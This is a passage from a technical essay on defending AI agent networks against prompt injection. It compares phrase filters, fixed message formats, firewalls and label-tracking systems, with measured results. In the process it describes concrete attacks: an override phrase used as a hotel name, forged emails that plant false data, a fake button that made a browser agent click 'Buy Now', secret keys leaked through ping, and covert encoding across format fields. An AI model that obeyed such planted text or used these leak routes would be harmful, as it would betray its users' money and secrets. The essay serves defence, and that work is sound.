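| Reworded to avoid the phrase list | 67% → 67% | 63% → 60% | 57% → 57% |

The improvement in the first row is large for the two small open models. For GPT-5, the difference could easily be due to chance because there were so few questions.

ChannelGuard also blocked all 30 attacks in tool outputs on each of five models, including two Claude models, but there was very little for it to prevent. Without ChannelGuard, these attacks succeeded twice on Qwen and never on the other four models.

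Hossain and colleagues traced each failed attack to whatever had stopped it first. In 90 attacks through tools and memory, GPT-5 without added defenses had no failures, but a filter run by Microsoft's Azure cloud service had stopped 54 of the attacks before the model could respond. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no such filter, handled all 90 itself. A company that saw only the attack success rate of zero could switch providers and unknowingly lose the filter's protection. Hossain and colleagues call such protection "borrowed safety" and recommend that evaluations report what stopped each attack.

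The third row shows the main weakness. The researchers reworded the attacks to keep their meaning and avoid the listed phrases, and the checks then made almost no difference. They had also worked out how far a blocked sentence must move to escape. If its cosine with the nearest phrase is c, its embedding has to move by at least

(c − 0.60) / √(1 − c²),

to a first approximation. A sentence with a cosine of 0.80 would need to move by about 0.33. This is a correct statement about embeddings that offers little security, because an attacker can move a sentence a long way by choosing different words for the same request.

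At a stricter threshold of 0.15, ChannelGuard blocked every direct attack on all three models, but it would probably block a lot of harmless text too, because almost any sentence is that similar to one of 20 phrases. At the normal threshold, it raised no false alarms on the open models and blocked one clean question in 30 on GPT-5. The clean inputs were general-knowledge questions. Messages between a company's agents would be a harder test because they are full of requests and deadlines.

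Shortening suspicious messages was a poor compromise. When ChannelGuard cut a user's question to its first two sentences, the result was safe 77 per cent of the time on GPT-5, 51 per cent on Qwen and 41 per cent on Llama, presumably because the malicious instruction was often in those two sentences. Hossain and colleagues suggest that blocking alone may be better at that point.

The checks on messages between agents, which matter most to the manufacturer, received the weakest test. The check on the planner's subtasks rarely blocked anything, and the check on the combined answers blocked nothing at the normal threshold. The check on workers' outputs stopped all 30 attempts to push Qwen's workers towards the same wrong answer, and 11 of 30 on Llama, where two attacks still succeeded. Without protection, only two had succeeded on either model. The experiment shows that a developer can check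 every handoff with little overhead, but how much this helps against an instruction that an agent has restated remains unclear.

Other defences in the same study coped better with rewording. A classifier based on Claude reduced the success rate of the reworded attacks to zero on the two open models and to 43 per cent on GPT-5. SmoothLLM, which sends the model several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers, reduced it to between 13 and 20 per cent. These figures may overstate how well the two defences work, because the attacks were adapted to ChannelGuard's phrase list and not to them. SmoothLLM's random alterations may also have garbled the marker that counted as success.

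### When the attacker adapts to the filter

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to make a model break its own rules). They tuned their attacks to each defence, using several general methods that included automated search, reinforcement learning and people working by hand. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences. Their developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

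The title refers to the attacker's chance to study a defence before attacking it. The results describe a determined attacker with many attempts and useful feedback. A stranger who plants one sentence on a web page may have neither, but might buy or copy an attack from someone who had both.

An April 2026 test points to an exception. It covered nine defence configurations and more than 20,000 attacks, and only output filtering in ordinary code withstood them. An output filter checks what the model has written before it is sent anywhere. Even if an attacker completely misleads the model, the output must still pass a program that applies fixed rules however persuasive the text is.

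Output filtering is still not a general answer to prompt injection, because it works best when developers can specify exactly what to look for. The manufacturer could give its filter a list of suppliers' account numbers. Before the payment agent sends an email, the filter would remove spaces and hyphens from the text, decode common encodings and compare every number with the list. Ordinary code can determine whether a listed number appears, because the answer depends only on the email itself.

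Whether a sentence works as an instruction depends on who reads it, what that reader is doing and which tools it has. "Please settle this today" is a normal request when it comes from the buyer and an attack when it comes from a web page. A filter that checks only the words can't distinguish the two. It also can't be given a complete list of the ways to phrase an instruction, as it can with the company's account numbers.

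The Australian Signals Directorate warns that searching for dirty words will not by itself stop a deliberate leak. A misled agent could spell out an account number in words or spread its digits over several emails. Short secrets are even harder to catch. A search for a contract price of 12.45 may flag an unrelated number that happens to match, and the agent can reveal nearly as much by writing "a little under twelve and a half". Searching is better suited to long, distinctive secrets such as passwords and account numbers.

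A filter for known secrets also protects only confidentiality. It would pass the order to pay the false account, because that number belongs to the attacker and is not on the company's list. For payments, the company could instead use the list to define what is allowed, as the guard's schema does, and block transfers to any account not on it. This works only if web text cannot change the list.

### A proof about efficient filters

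Better training might close some of these gaps. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can be good enough.

The argument uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that takes a known amount of computing time to solve and that extra processors cannot speed up. The attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and answer the request. The filter has less time, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one and could block it only by blocking harmless prompts as well.

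The proof relies on standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, chiefly that nobody can solve the puzzles faster than expected, and on the filter having less computing power than the model. A company could use a filter as powerful as the model it protects, but this would be expensive, and an attacker might mislead both in the same way.

The result shows that for some models, no efficient filter works. It does not show that this is true of every model, or that the agents now in use would unpack a puzzle hidden in an innocent-looking market report. Practical attacks are also much simpler. The filters in the experiments failed because the attacks had been reworded, and a better filter might have caught them.

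Hiding the puzzle also requires ordinary prompts to vary enough that an attacker can encode it in a choice among many natural wordings. Prose allows many such choices, but an invoice number that must match an open order allows practically none. The proof is therefore a reason to doubt filters for free text, but not guards that verify price lists.

Ball and colleagues also describe a setting in which filtering a model's output is computationally intractable. This is compatible with the success of output filtering in the April test, because code can easily find a known string, but recognising every harmful text, including disguised ones, is much harder.

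### The case for imperfect filters

There is still a case for filters, because many attacks are crude. An attacker who puts the same instruction on thousands of web pages has not studied the manufacturer's defences, and even ChannelGuard's 20 phrases cut the success rate of direct attacks on a small model from 80 to 3 per cent. The checks take only a few milliseconds, and attackers have to spend time adapting to them. The guard also logs blocked attempts, so the company can see that someone is trying to attack it.

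This is a good argument for installing a filter. It is also consistent with established practice, since GCSB recommends antivirus scans alongside conversion and verification even though antivirus software misses new malware. The Australian Signals Directorate asks for layers of controls, so that a single failure will not compromise security, and for some diversity among them. Combining a phrase list with a trained classifier provides more diversity than using two copies of the same classifier.

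The argument is weaker as a reason to give the payment agent more power. Suppose a filter stops 98 per cent of attempts, about as many as DataFilter did, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

An attacker who learns from the failures would do better than this. A filter that misses one message in fifty is excellent for spam, because each miss wastes a few seconds of somebody's time, but one miss by the payment agent's filter could cost the full amount of an invoice.

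Filters also block some honest messages. If the agents exchanged a thousand honest messages a day and the filter blocked 3 per cent of them, somebody would have to review 30 a day, and a tired reviewer may begin to approve them without reading closely. The company could reduce this work by having the filter delay only messages that lead to payments or changes in supplier records.

The manufacturer should probably filter the research agent's reports for crude attacks, but set the payment agent's permissions as if there were no filter. It could put more trust in the code that compares outgoing emails with its list of account numbers, and the most trust in the code that refuses to pay any account not on that list.

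## Replacing free text with fixed message formats

The guards on military networks work best with fixed-format messages, because code can check every field. Agents could do the same by sending each other only numbers, dates, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, with ordinary code rejecting everything else. This would stop a planted sentence from passing from the research agent to the analyst agent, though a false price could still get through.

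### Four permitted types

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a design that divides an agent in two. A quarantined agent reads untrusted text, and a privileged agent, which never sees that text, chooses all privileged actions. In Simon Willison's 2023 version, the quarantined agent returns its results as opaque variables, which the privileged agent can pass to the user but cannot read. This works for summarising emails, since only the user needs to read the summary. It fails when the privileged agent needs the content to choose its next action, as when a programming agent has to fix the bug described in a report.

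Jacob and colleagues therefore let the quarantined agent return some values that the privileged agent can read. Each value must be an integer, a decimal number, a true-or-false value or a choice from a list of strings that the designer has vetted. A message, which they call a handoff, may combine several values. The design enforces these rules with a feature, offered by most model providers, that forces a model's output to fit a set format.

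The designer also has to limit the length of any list, because a long enough series of permitted values could spell out a sentence. A single integer could do the same if it had enough digits. Jacob and colleagues' general definition of an integer has no maximum, so a careful designer would give every number a range.

The design does not restrict what the privileged agent sends to the quarantined one. Jacob and colleagues consider this safe because the quarantined agent has no control over actions. That lack of control protects integrity, but the manufacturer's analyst agent could still leak secrets in a question to the research agent.

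### Shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs

Jacob and colleagues tested the design on three tasks in which the agent has to act on what strangers write. The table compares ordinary agents with the protected versions.

| Task and model | What the quarantined agent passes on | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
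| Scheduling a meeting, GPT-4o | A list of one-hour time slots | 90% → 91% | 63% → 0% |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | The type of bug, the likely size of the fix and the places to look | 68.3% → 45% | 98.9% → 0% |

In the shopping task, a planted review called the product a banned substance and told the agent to leave the page. The quarantined agent scored each review for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The privileged agent used only the median scores and the number of reviews. The median is a sensible choice because one dishonest review among many can barely move it.

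The scheduling attack was an email asking for the user's whole calendar, including a description of every event. The format allowed only proposed meeting times, so the request never reached the agent that could see the calendar.

Bug reports were harder to reduce to fixed values. The quarantined agent identified each suspicious file by its position in a sorted list, since a file name is itself text, and gave the first and last lines to examine. A planner that had never seen the report then wrote three repair plans in ordinary prose, and a judge that had seen it chose one by returning a number. This lets the privileged side work with detailed prose while the untrusted side only selects from it.

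Even so, the protected agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to how much real bug reports depend on natural-language explanation. They also needed considerable testing to find a format that worked this well.

Jacob and colleagues used a single fixed injection for each task, which would normally be weak evidence for an attack success rate of zero. Here the zero follows mainly from the design, because the attacker's words never reach the agent that acts. But the guarantee covers only injected instructions, not deception, which their threat model excludes. A false bug report could still send the agent to the wrong file.

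### Learning a format from harmless conversations

In all three tasks, both halves of the agent belonged to the same designer. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) consider a personal assistant that deals with a company's agent, such as one that sells holidays. The assistant's owner cannot make the other agent use a particular format, so the owner's software, called the Language Converter Firewall, has to convert each incoming message into that format.

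Writing a format by hand for every kind of business would be slow, so a language model drafts it from examples. The model reads harmless conversations between assistants and outside agents and creates a key, or named field, for each kind of information they exchange. For each key it lists the permitted values, such as "standard", "deluxe" and "suite" for a hotel room. If there are too many values to list, it specifies a type, such as a number or a date. It allows free text only for proper names. A person may then review the draft and remove any key that collects too much information.

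The examples deliberately include no attacks, because if they showed outside agents repeatedly asking for medical histories, the model might add a field for them to the format. The finished formats for travel, property and insurance had between 112 and 217 keys.

### How a malicious name becomes "hotel_3"

In one example, a travel agent sends a message recommending two hotels in Berlin, at €145 and €89 a night. In the same message, it asks for the user's usual travel budget, and for their employer's name because a corporate rate could save 15 to 20 per cent.

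A language model first turns the message into keys and values. Abdelnabi and colleagues chose a model because people and agents phrase dates and prices in too many ways for a conventional parser. An attacker may mislead the model. In the example, the model's output includes an unwanted request for the employer's name and a note about corporate discounts.

Ordinary code then checks every field. It deletes any key that is not in the format and any value that its key does not allow. A star rating has to be a whole number from 1 to 5, and a date range has to contain two valid dates. This removes the request for the employer's name and the sales talk. The question about the budget is kept as a "yes" in the field that the format provides for it.

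Hotel names remain a problem because nobody can list every hotel in advance. An attacker could call a hotel "Ignore previous instructions", and that name would legitimately belong in the message. So the code keeps the real name in a table and gives the assistant a substitute such as "hotel_3". When the assistant asks to book hotel_3, the code puts the real name back before sending the reply.

The assistant can no longer infer anything from the name or use what it knows about the hotel's reputation. The malicious name becomes readable again once the code restores it, so another agent that processed the booking would need the same protection. The manufacturer could replace vendors' names in this way, but its code should first compare each name with the supplier records. Otherwise the analyst agent would not recognise vendor_3 as a firm that had delivered faulty parts the year before.

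### The data abstraction firewall and the results

Even when a request fits the format, an assistant can reveal more than the request requires, as language models tend to do. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore put a second firewall between the user's records and the assistant, in which a model rewrites each record before the assistant sees it. The model changes an exact address to "Paris area" and an age of 45 to "adult", and it deletes passport numbers.

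The rewriting model receives only the records and a set of rules, so an outside agent cannot persuade it. Another model wrote the rules after comparing harmless conversations with attacks, because writing them required examples of acceptable and excessive disclosure. This firewall gives a weaker guarantee than the converter because no program checks the rewritten text.

The researchers tested both firewalls on 864 attacks in which an outside agent carried on a normal business conversation while pursuing a hidden goal. The agent tried to extract personal information in the privacy attacks, and to change the user's plans or trigger unauthorised actions in the security attacks. The table gives success rates against GPT-5 in the travel conversations.

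| Protection | Privacy attacks | Security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Data abstraction only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Language converter only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The converter accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful security attacks, and the difference between 1.1 and 3.3 per cent is within the margin of error. Protecting privacy required both firewalls. Across all three kinds of business, the two together reduced the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84.7 to 10.2 per cent and that of security attacks from 60.4 to 3.4 per cent. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 16.8 per cent of privacy attacks still succeeded.

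Plan quality suffered little. In the privacy tests across all three businesses, ratings of GPT-5's plans rose slightly, while the share of required items that its plans covered fell from 96.6 to 91.5 per cent. The attack figures may somewhat understate the risk, because the outside agent in the benchmark is instructed to give up after a few turns if the assistant resists, and a real attacker might be more persistent.

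### Counting the bits in a message

A fixed format also makes it possible to calculate how much an attacker can communicate. Suppose the research agent may send the analyst agent only a recommendation for one of eight approved suppliers. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, uses the standard result that a noiseless channel with M distinguishable messages carries at most log₂ M bits each time. For eight suppliers, this is

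log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

If the analyst agent can tell that the code has blocked something, a rejection also counts as a message, so there are nine possible outcomes and the limit rises to about 3.2 bits.

The limit is the same however much the research agent read. Hossain and colleagues prove a similar result for ChannelGuard, which passes, shortens or blocks each message. The choice among these three verdicts carries at most log₂ 3 bits (about 1.58), but any text that ChannelGuard forwards can carry far more.

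English carries roughly one bit per letter, because spelling and grammar make most letters easy to guess. A 100-letter sentence therefore needs about 100 bits and cannot fit in a three-bit message. Three bits limit an attacker to eight possible messages, but one of those could name the wrong supplier, which may be enough for the attack to succeed.

A more useful market report would have several fields. The table shows how much each could carry and what a false value might do.

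| Field | Permitted values | Most it can carry | Effect of a false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | One of 8 | 3 bits | The order goes to the wrong firm |
| Price of a bolt | 1 cent to $10, in whole cents | 10 bits | An expensive firm looks cheap |
| Delivery time | 1 to 52 weeks | 5.7 bits | A reliable firm looks slow |
| In stock | Yes or no | 1 bit | The company buys elsewhere |
| Bank account | Any ten digits | 33.2 bits | A payment goes to the attacker |

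The first four fields together carry fewer than 20 bits. Adding a "notes" field for free text would undo the restriction, even if code checked that the field was present and not too long. This may partly explain why the filter Paul and Nandy tested let some attacks through even though it compared every message with the expected format.

A series of n supplier recommendations can carry 3n bits, so 34 of them could in principle encode a 100-letter sentence. This is a minor danger when messages go up to the analyst agent, which has no reason to decode a month of recommendations. It is much more serious when messages go down to the research agent, because an outside accomplice may be waiting to decode them. A compromised analyst agent that can ask about any of eight types of part could leak a ten-digit account number in 12 requests, since 8¹² is more than 10¹⁰. The accomplice would only need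 to see which parts the research agent looked up, perhaps by running a website the agent visits. A daily limit on requests would slow the leak but not stop it.

Short lists also let the company test every message. It could send the analyst agent each of the eight recommendations and see what the agent does. Metere applies similar reasoning to an agent's tool calls. If code reduces every call to one of ten permitted kinds or a rejection, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible sequences of eight calls, and a program can check them all against a rule. The first four fields of the market report allow 832,000 combinations in a single message, so the company could test its ordinary code on all of them, but probably not a language model.

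### Short hints as a compromise

*Twin Agent*, a later paper that shares three authors with the work on type-directed privilege separation, allows more useful messages at greater risk. The agent that reads untrusted text may send the privileged agent a free-text hint, usually no more than 100 characters long. A detector checks each hint for signs of injection. The reading agent can see what the privileged agent has done so far, so the hint needs to include only what is missing for the next step.

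GPT-5.2 fixed 62.5 per cent of 232 software bugs with the hints, 61.2 per cent with no protection, and none when the two agents could not communicate. Static attacks never succeeded.

The researchers then wrote hints designed to persuade the privileged agent, and planted instructions telling the reading agent to copy them word for word. The reading agent always did so in a single-step test. In full runs, the privileged agent carried out the malicious action in 11 of the 232 cases (4.7 per cent). Allowing longer hints increased both the number of bugs fixed and the success of attacks.

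A 100-character hint can hold about 650 bits, far more than a choice from a list of eight suppliers, so it offers a different kind of protection. This protection assumes that a short text cannot both escape the detector and persuade a strong model, and the researchers offer no formal guarantee. The results cannot be compared exactly with those for fixed types because the two studies used different bugs and agents. Still, hints look like the better choice for fixing bugs when a person reviews the result, but a failure rate of 4.7 per cent is far too high for the payment agent.

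### False values in valid fields

Code can check that a price is a number within the expected range, but it cannot verify from the message that anyone offered that price. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that an outside agent can fill valid fields with invented ratings and prices. They add that the converter may make this worse, because it removes the pushy language that might have made an assistant suspicious. They suggest comparing numbers with a trusted source and flagging implausible offers, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night.

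Even a true value can do harm. About three-quarters of the security attacks that still succeeded against the two firewalls were attempts to change the user's preferences, mostly in insurance. The outside agent proposed a real product that fitted the format, and the assistant accepted it although the user did not need it.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how an outsider can get false values into an agent's work without giving it any instruction. In this attack, called agent data injection, the model mistakes the attacker's text for trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender.

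For example, an attacker sends an email whose body contains what looks like the end of one email and the beginning of another, from Alice. The mail program treats all of this as one email body, but a language model may interpret it as two emails, the second written by Alice. The imitation can be inexact. GPT-5.2 accepted the false data in 39 per cent of tests even when the attacker used dollar signs where the real format had quotation marks.

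The attack also worked on commercial products. A fake button in a product review led Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, to click "Buy Now" when the user had asked only for a summary of the reviews. The agent was still trying to do what the user wanted, so a check for unexpected goals would not have detected the attack.

Choi and colleagues added 108 of these data injections to AgentDojo and ran them against GPT-5.2. With no extra defences, ordinary injections succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time and data injections 49.1 per cent. Giving untrusted text to a quarantined model reduced the success rate of data injections only to 25 per cent, because they misled that model into passing on the wrong values. Strict label tracking stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of normal tasks the agent completed from 86.5 to 36.5 per cent.

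All these attacks entered through free text, such as the body of an email, so they did not break a channel limited to fixed types, but they show how a false value can get into one. At the manufacturer, a stranger's email could contain a forged message from a real supplier. The quarantined agent might then report that supplier 4 had changed its bank account and give a ten-digit number, and every field would pass the format check.

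The company can reduce this risk by having code copy the sender's address from the mail server, so that no model has to work out who wrote what. Choi and colleagues also tried adding a random suffix, which an attacker cannot predict, to the genuine field names. Data injections then succeeded 28.7 per cent of the time, with little loss of usefulness. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a bank statement that it had to total.

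For payments, the best protection is to leave the account number out of the message format, as in the Clark–Wilson procedure that accepts only an invoice number.

A model restricted to a fixed list of answers can still be persuaded. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) tested Jev, a decision model that writes no text and can only choose among options set by a developer. Planted content raised the average probability of the attacker's option by 0.043 and caused Jev to select it in 1.8 per cent of cases. The rate is low, but a format check would pass every one of those choices because the attacker's option was on the list.

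### Tasks that fit and tasks that lose their purpose

Fixed formats suit tasks in which the designer knows beforehand what the receiver will need to decide, such as comparing prices, arranging meetings, booking rooms and reordering parts. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect their converter to be less effective for writing code or open-ended collaboration, where more fields would have to contain free text.

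Fixed message formats do not suit summarising, because the text itself is the product. A market report reduced to four fields may be enough for choosing a supplier, but it will omit that a supplier's main factory has flooded unless someone included a field for that. If only the buyer needs to read the summary, the agents can pass it along as an opaque variable and display it on the buyer's screen. If another agent must read and act on it, the company has to accept the risks of free text.

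A fixed format suits only part of a negotiation. Two agents can use one to exchange offers on price, quantity and delivery date. But a supplier that cannot meet the date might suggest a similar part, or offer to deliver half the order now in exchange for a longer contract. The format allows these proposals only if its designer anticipated them, and finding terms that neither side had considered is often the reason to negotiate.

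The manufacturer could add "other" to the list of message types. Whenever an agent selects "other", the code would hold the original text for a human buyer to read, while routine offers would stay in the fixed format. This works only if unusual messages are rare, and an attacker could send hundreds of them to wear the buyer down.

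## Tracking labels through an agent's work

Agents that summarise or negotiate have to exchange free text, and some of it will come from strangers. Information-flow control lets an agent read such text but restricts what the agent may do afterwards. The runtime labels data, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before the agent releases data or acts on it. The runtime must record where text came from, which ordinary code can do, but it doesn't need to judge whether the text is dangerous.

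### Labels, contexts and checks

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, add labels to the ordinary agent loop in a system called FIDES. Each tool result arrives with a label. A web search returns public, untrusted data, and a query to the manufacturer's supplier records returns private, trusted data. The runtime also keeps a label for the agent's context. When a message m enters the context, the runtime sets

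label(context) ← label(context) ⊔ label(m),

where ⊔ is Denning's join. One private item makes the whole context private, and one untrusted item makes it untrusted. Whatever the model writes next gets the context's label.

When the model asks for a tool, the runtime checks the labels against a policy before running the tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only in a trusted context. The second allows data to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy alone would not stop an injected instruction, but would keep it from causing a forbidden disclosure.

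A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent answering emails for a user called Alex. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. If the agent reads both emails before it replies, only people who could read both may read the reply:

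{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The runtime therefore won't let the agent send the reply to Marco on its own. Labels have an advantage here over a detector of malicious text, which would have found nothing because there was no attack. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the agent could have sent the reply.

The check has to cover every channel through which data can leave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code in which an attacker hid instructions in a code file, telling the agent to read secret keys and then run "ping", a command that tests whether a computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data, but it let ping run without approval. The attack put the keys into the address that ping looked up, so the lookup sent them out. Labeling the keys private would have helped only if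 the policy had treated ping as a tool that sends data.

### The three agents, call by call

The table follows the false bank notice through the manufacturer's agents. The research agent starts with a request that contains nothing private, and the analyst agent has already opened the supplier records.

| Call | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent opens the web page | Its context becomes public, untrusted | Allowed |
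| Research agent sends its report to the analyst agent | The message is public, untrusted | Allowed, with the label attached |
| Analyst agent reads the report | Its context goes from private, trusted to private, untrusted | Allowed |
| Analyst agent asks the research agent for a vendor who can beat a contract price | The message is private, and the research agent may receive only public data | Blocked |
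| Analyst agent tries to change the supplier's account number | The change requires a trusted context | Blocked |
| Analyst agent sends an order to the payment agent | The message is private, untrusted | Allowed, with the label attached |
| Payment agent reads the order and tries to pay | Its context is now private, untrusted, and payment requires trusted | Blocked |
| Payment agent tries to email contract prices to an outsider | The context is private, and the recipient may read only public data | Blocked |

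Two of these calls depend on a label that travels with a message. The label has to be in a field that the runtime fills in, because a misled model could write "trusted" into the text. If the order's label were lost, the payment agent's runtime would have to assign a default label to a message from a familiar sender. If that default were "trusted", the payment would go through.

Microsoft's implementation carries labels in the metadata fields of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Older tools that don't understand the labels ignore them, so they can still work with newer tools, but data loses its label when it passes through an older one.

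Labels also have to stay with data when it is saved to a file. In *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell built for agents, the agent passes its context label with every command. The shell gives each output the combined label of all the inputs that may have influenced it. It stores this label with the file itself, so the label remains in later sessions and when the file is given a second name. If an analyst agent saved a note about the new bank account on Monday, the note would still be labeled untrusted on Tuesday.

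Label tracking is easy to get wrong. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested it on 30 cases in which information crossed from one session or agent to another. FIDES missed 25 of them, and the paper's own tracker missed 2. The paper's tracker had the advantage of being tested by its own developers, but a system that tracks labels within one agent's run has no obvious way to track them beyond that run.

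### Everything becomes untrusted

The same checks that stop the false notice also stop legitimate payments. Once the analyst agent has read the market report, every order it sends is labeled untrusted, including orders to pay invoices that have nothing to do with the web. Security researchers call an untrusted label a "taint" and call this problem "over-tainting".

In ordinary software, a line such as c := a + b shows that c depends only on a and b. A language model has no such line to inspect, and any input token may influence any output token (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, *GIF*, 2026). The only safe assumption is that the output depends on the whole context, but the context's label can then quickly become too restrictive to be useful (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). In the test in *Ghost in the Agent*, FIDES raised an alarm in 94 of the 140 cases in which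 nothing passed from the source to the action.

The company could give the analyst agent an empty context after every web report, as Biba's users restarted their programs, but the agent would then forget the comparison it had just made. Researchers have instead tried to keep the untrusted text out of the context, or to estimate which parts of the context affected the agent's output.

### Planning without reading

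Willison's dual-model design takes the first route. The planner handles untrusted text only as variables whose contents it cannot read, so nothing untrusted enters its context and the context stays trusted.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others presented in 2025, turns this into a program. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes how a privileged model translates the user's request into code before seeing any results, and an interpreter then runs the code while the quarantined model fills in values. For the manufacturer, the code might fetch the market report, have the quarantined model extract the prices, compare them with the supplier records and show the buyer the result. A sentence in the report can change the prices but can't add a payment, because the code has no line that pays anyone.

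A fixed program can still pass a bad value to the right tool. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for which values it accepts. A payment tool's policy could require the account number to come from the supplier records. Girrens and Wang point out that this flexibility makes the protection only as good as each hand-written policy.

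FIDES hides less from the planner. If a tool result would leave the context's label unchanged, the planner sees it in full. Otherwise, the runtime puts the restricted parts in variables and shows the planner the rest. For example, the planner might see an email's date but not its subject or body. It can still pass the hidden body to another tool without reading it. The policy can require an email's recipient to be trusted while allowing its text to be untrusted.

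In some tasks, the planner needs information from untrusted data before it can choose the next step. Costa and colleagues give the example of reading three emails and creating a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no, and it records the answer's type in the label, so a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence. This again uses a fixed message format, but inside one agent and only where the planner needs it.

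### Plans that last from one day to the next

An agent with a memory has a further problem, which Girrens and Wang illustrate with an example. On Monday the user asks the agent to fetch an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. The planner needs some information from Monday to know which invoice the user means, but if it has to read the stored invoice to find out, the hidden instruction can influence it.

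The SPA system stores each result with its label and a short description that the planner wrote before the result existed, such as "details of the Acme invoice". The planner sees the descriptions but not the contents. It writes one complete plan from six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask the quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, or loop.

Ordinary code then works through the plan and computes each value's label before any tool runs. A stored result keeps its original label when it is retrieved. A step inside a branch also takes on the label of the branch's condition, so the check catches Denning's implicit flows, such as an order cancelled because of a web page's content.

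If one call would break the policy, SPA rejects the entire plan and doesn't ask the planner for another. An agent that kept revising its plan until it passed the check would be searching for gaps in the policy. On Tuesday, SPA would find the invoice but refuse the payment because the account number is untrusted.

### What the systems cost on AgentDojo

The table gives the main results on AgentDojo. For the first two rows, the percentages are averages of the four settings.

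| System | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner with label checks | GPT-4o | None | 84% → 42% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | None | 84% → 50% |
| CaMeL | o3 | None within its threat model | 84% → 77% |
| SPA, with label checks off and then on | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.4% → 0% | 53% → 29% |

CaMeL's figures come from its developers, as quoted by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They measure tasks completed under attack, while the other systems' figures measure tasks completed with no attack. This difference matters a little, because *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite content the task needs, such as the bill to be paid, and no defence can then complete the task. The systems also ran on different models, so the table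 can't be used to rank them. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

Adding checks to the ordinary GPT-4o planner cut the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero, but over-tainting halved the planner's usefulness. The share of team-chat tasks it completed fell from 93 to 20 per cent. FIDES raised that share to 48 per cent.

The hidden variables alone didn't stop every attack. With its policy checks switched off, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because the planner could open a variable and continue. With the checks on, the benchmark counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues reviewed them by hand and found that none had really succeeded. In some of the cases they reclassified, the benchmark had counted an attack as successful even though the policy had blocked its tool call.

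Two features of the test make the zero less impressive. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that any of AgentDojo's attacks uses, so the labels were certain to be right, whereas a company labelling its own data has no list of the fields attackers will use. Their policies also didn't check tool arguments for integrity, so a false account number in a hidden variable could still have been used in a payment.

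Better models would help, up to a point. FIDES completed 41 per cent of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68 per cent with OpenAI's o1, which handled variables better. But in 44 per cent of the banking tasks, the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent finds in the data. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and once it has read the file, the policy blocks the payment. With GPT-4o, FIDES already completed 52.5 per cent of the banking tasks, close to the 56 per cent in which the sequence doesn't depend on the data. A better planner would probably complete few additional banking tasks unless somebody relaxed the policy.

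SPA's results give the least support for label checks. Without them, SPA let only 4 of 949 attacks succeed, because it fixed the plan before reading anything. Adding the checks stopped those four attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. In a version of the benchmark that Girrens and Wang spread over several queries, the checks reduced task completion from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent and attack success from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. That 0.2 per cent includes two runs in which the benchmark recorded a success even though SPA had rejected the plan.

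AgentDojo's attacks are mostly instructions, which a fixed plan is good at ignoring, so on this evidence alone a company might reasonably use the fixed plan without labels. But a fixed plan does nothing to stop the agent from using a false value that appears where the correct one should be. Choi and colleagues' data injections sometimes got past a quarantined model but never past strict label tracking. The manufacturer's bank notice is an attack of this kind, so labels are probably worth using for its payment agent.

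### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

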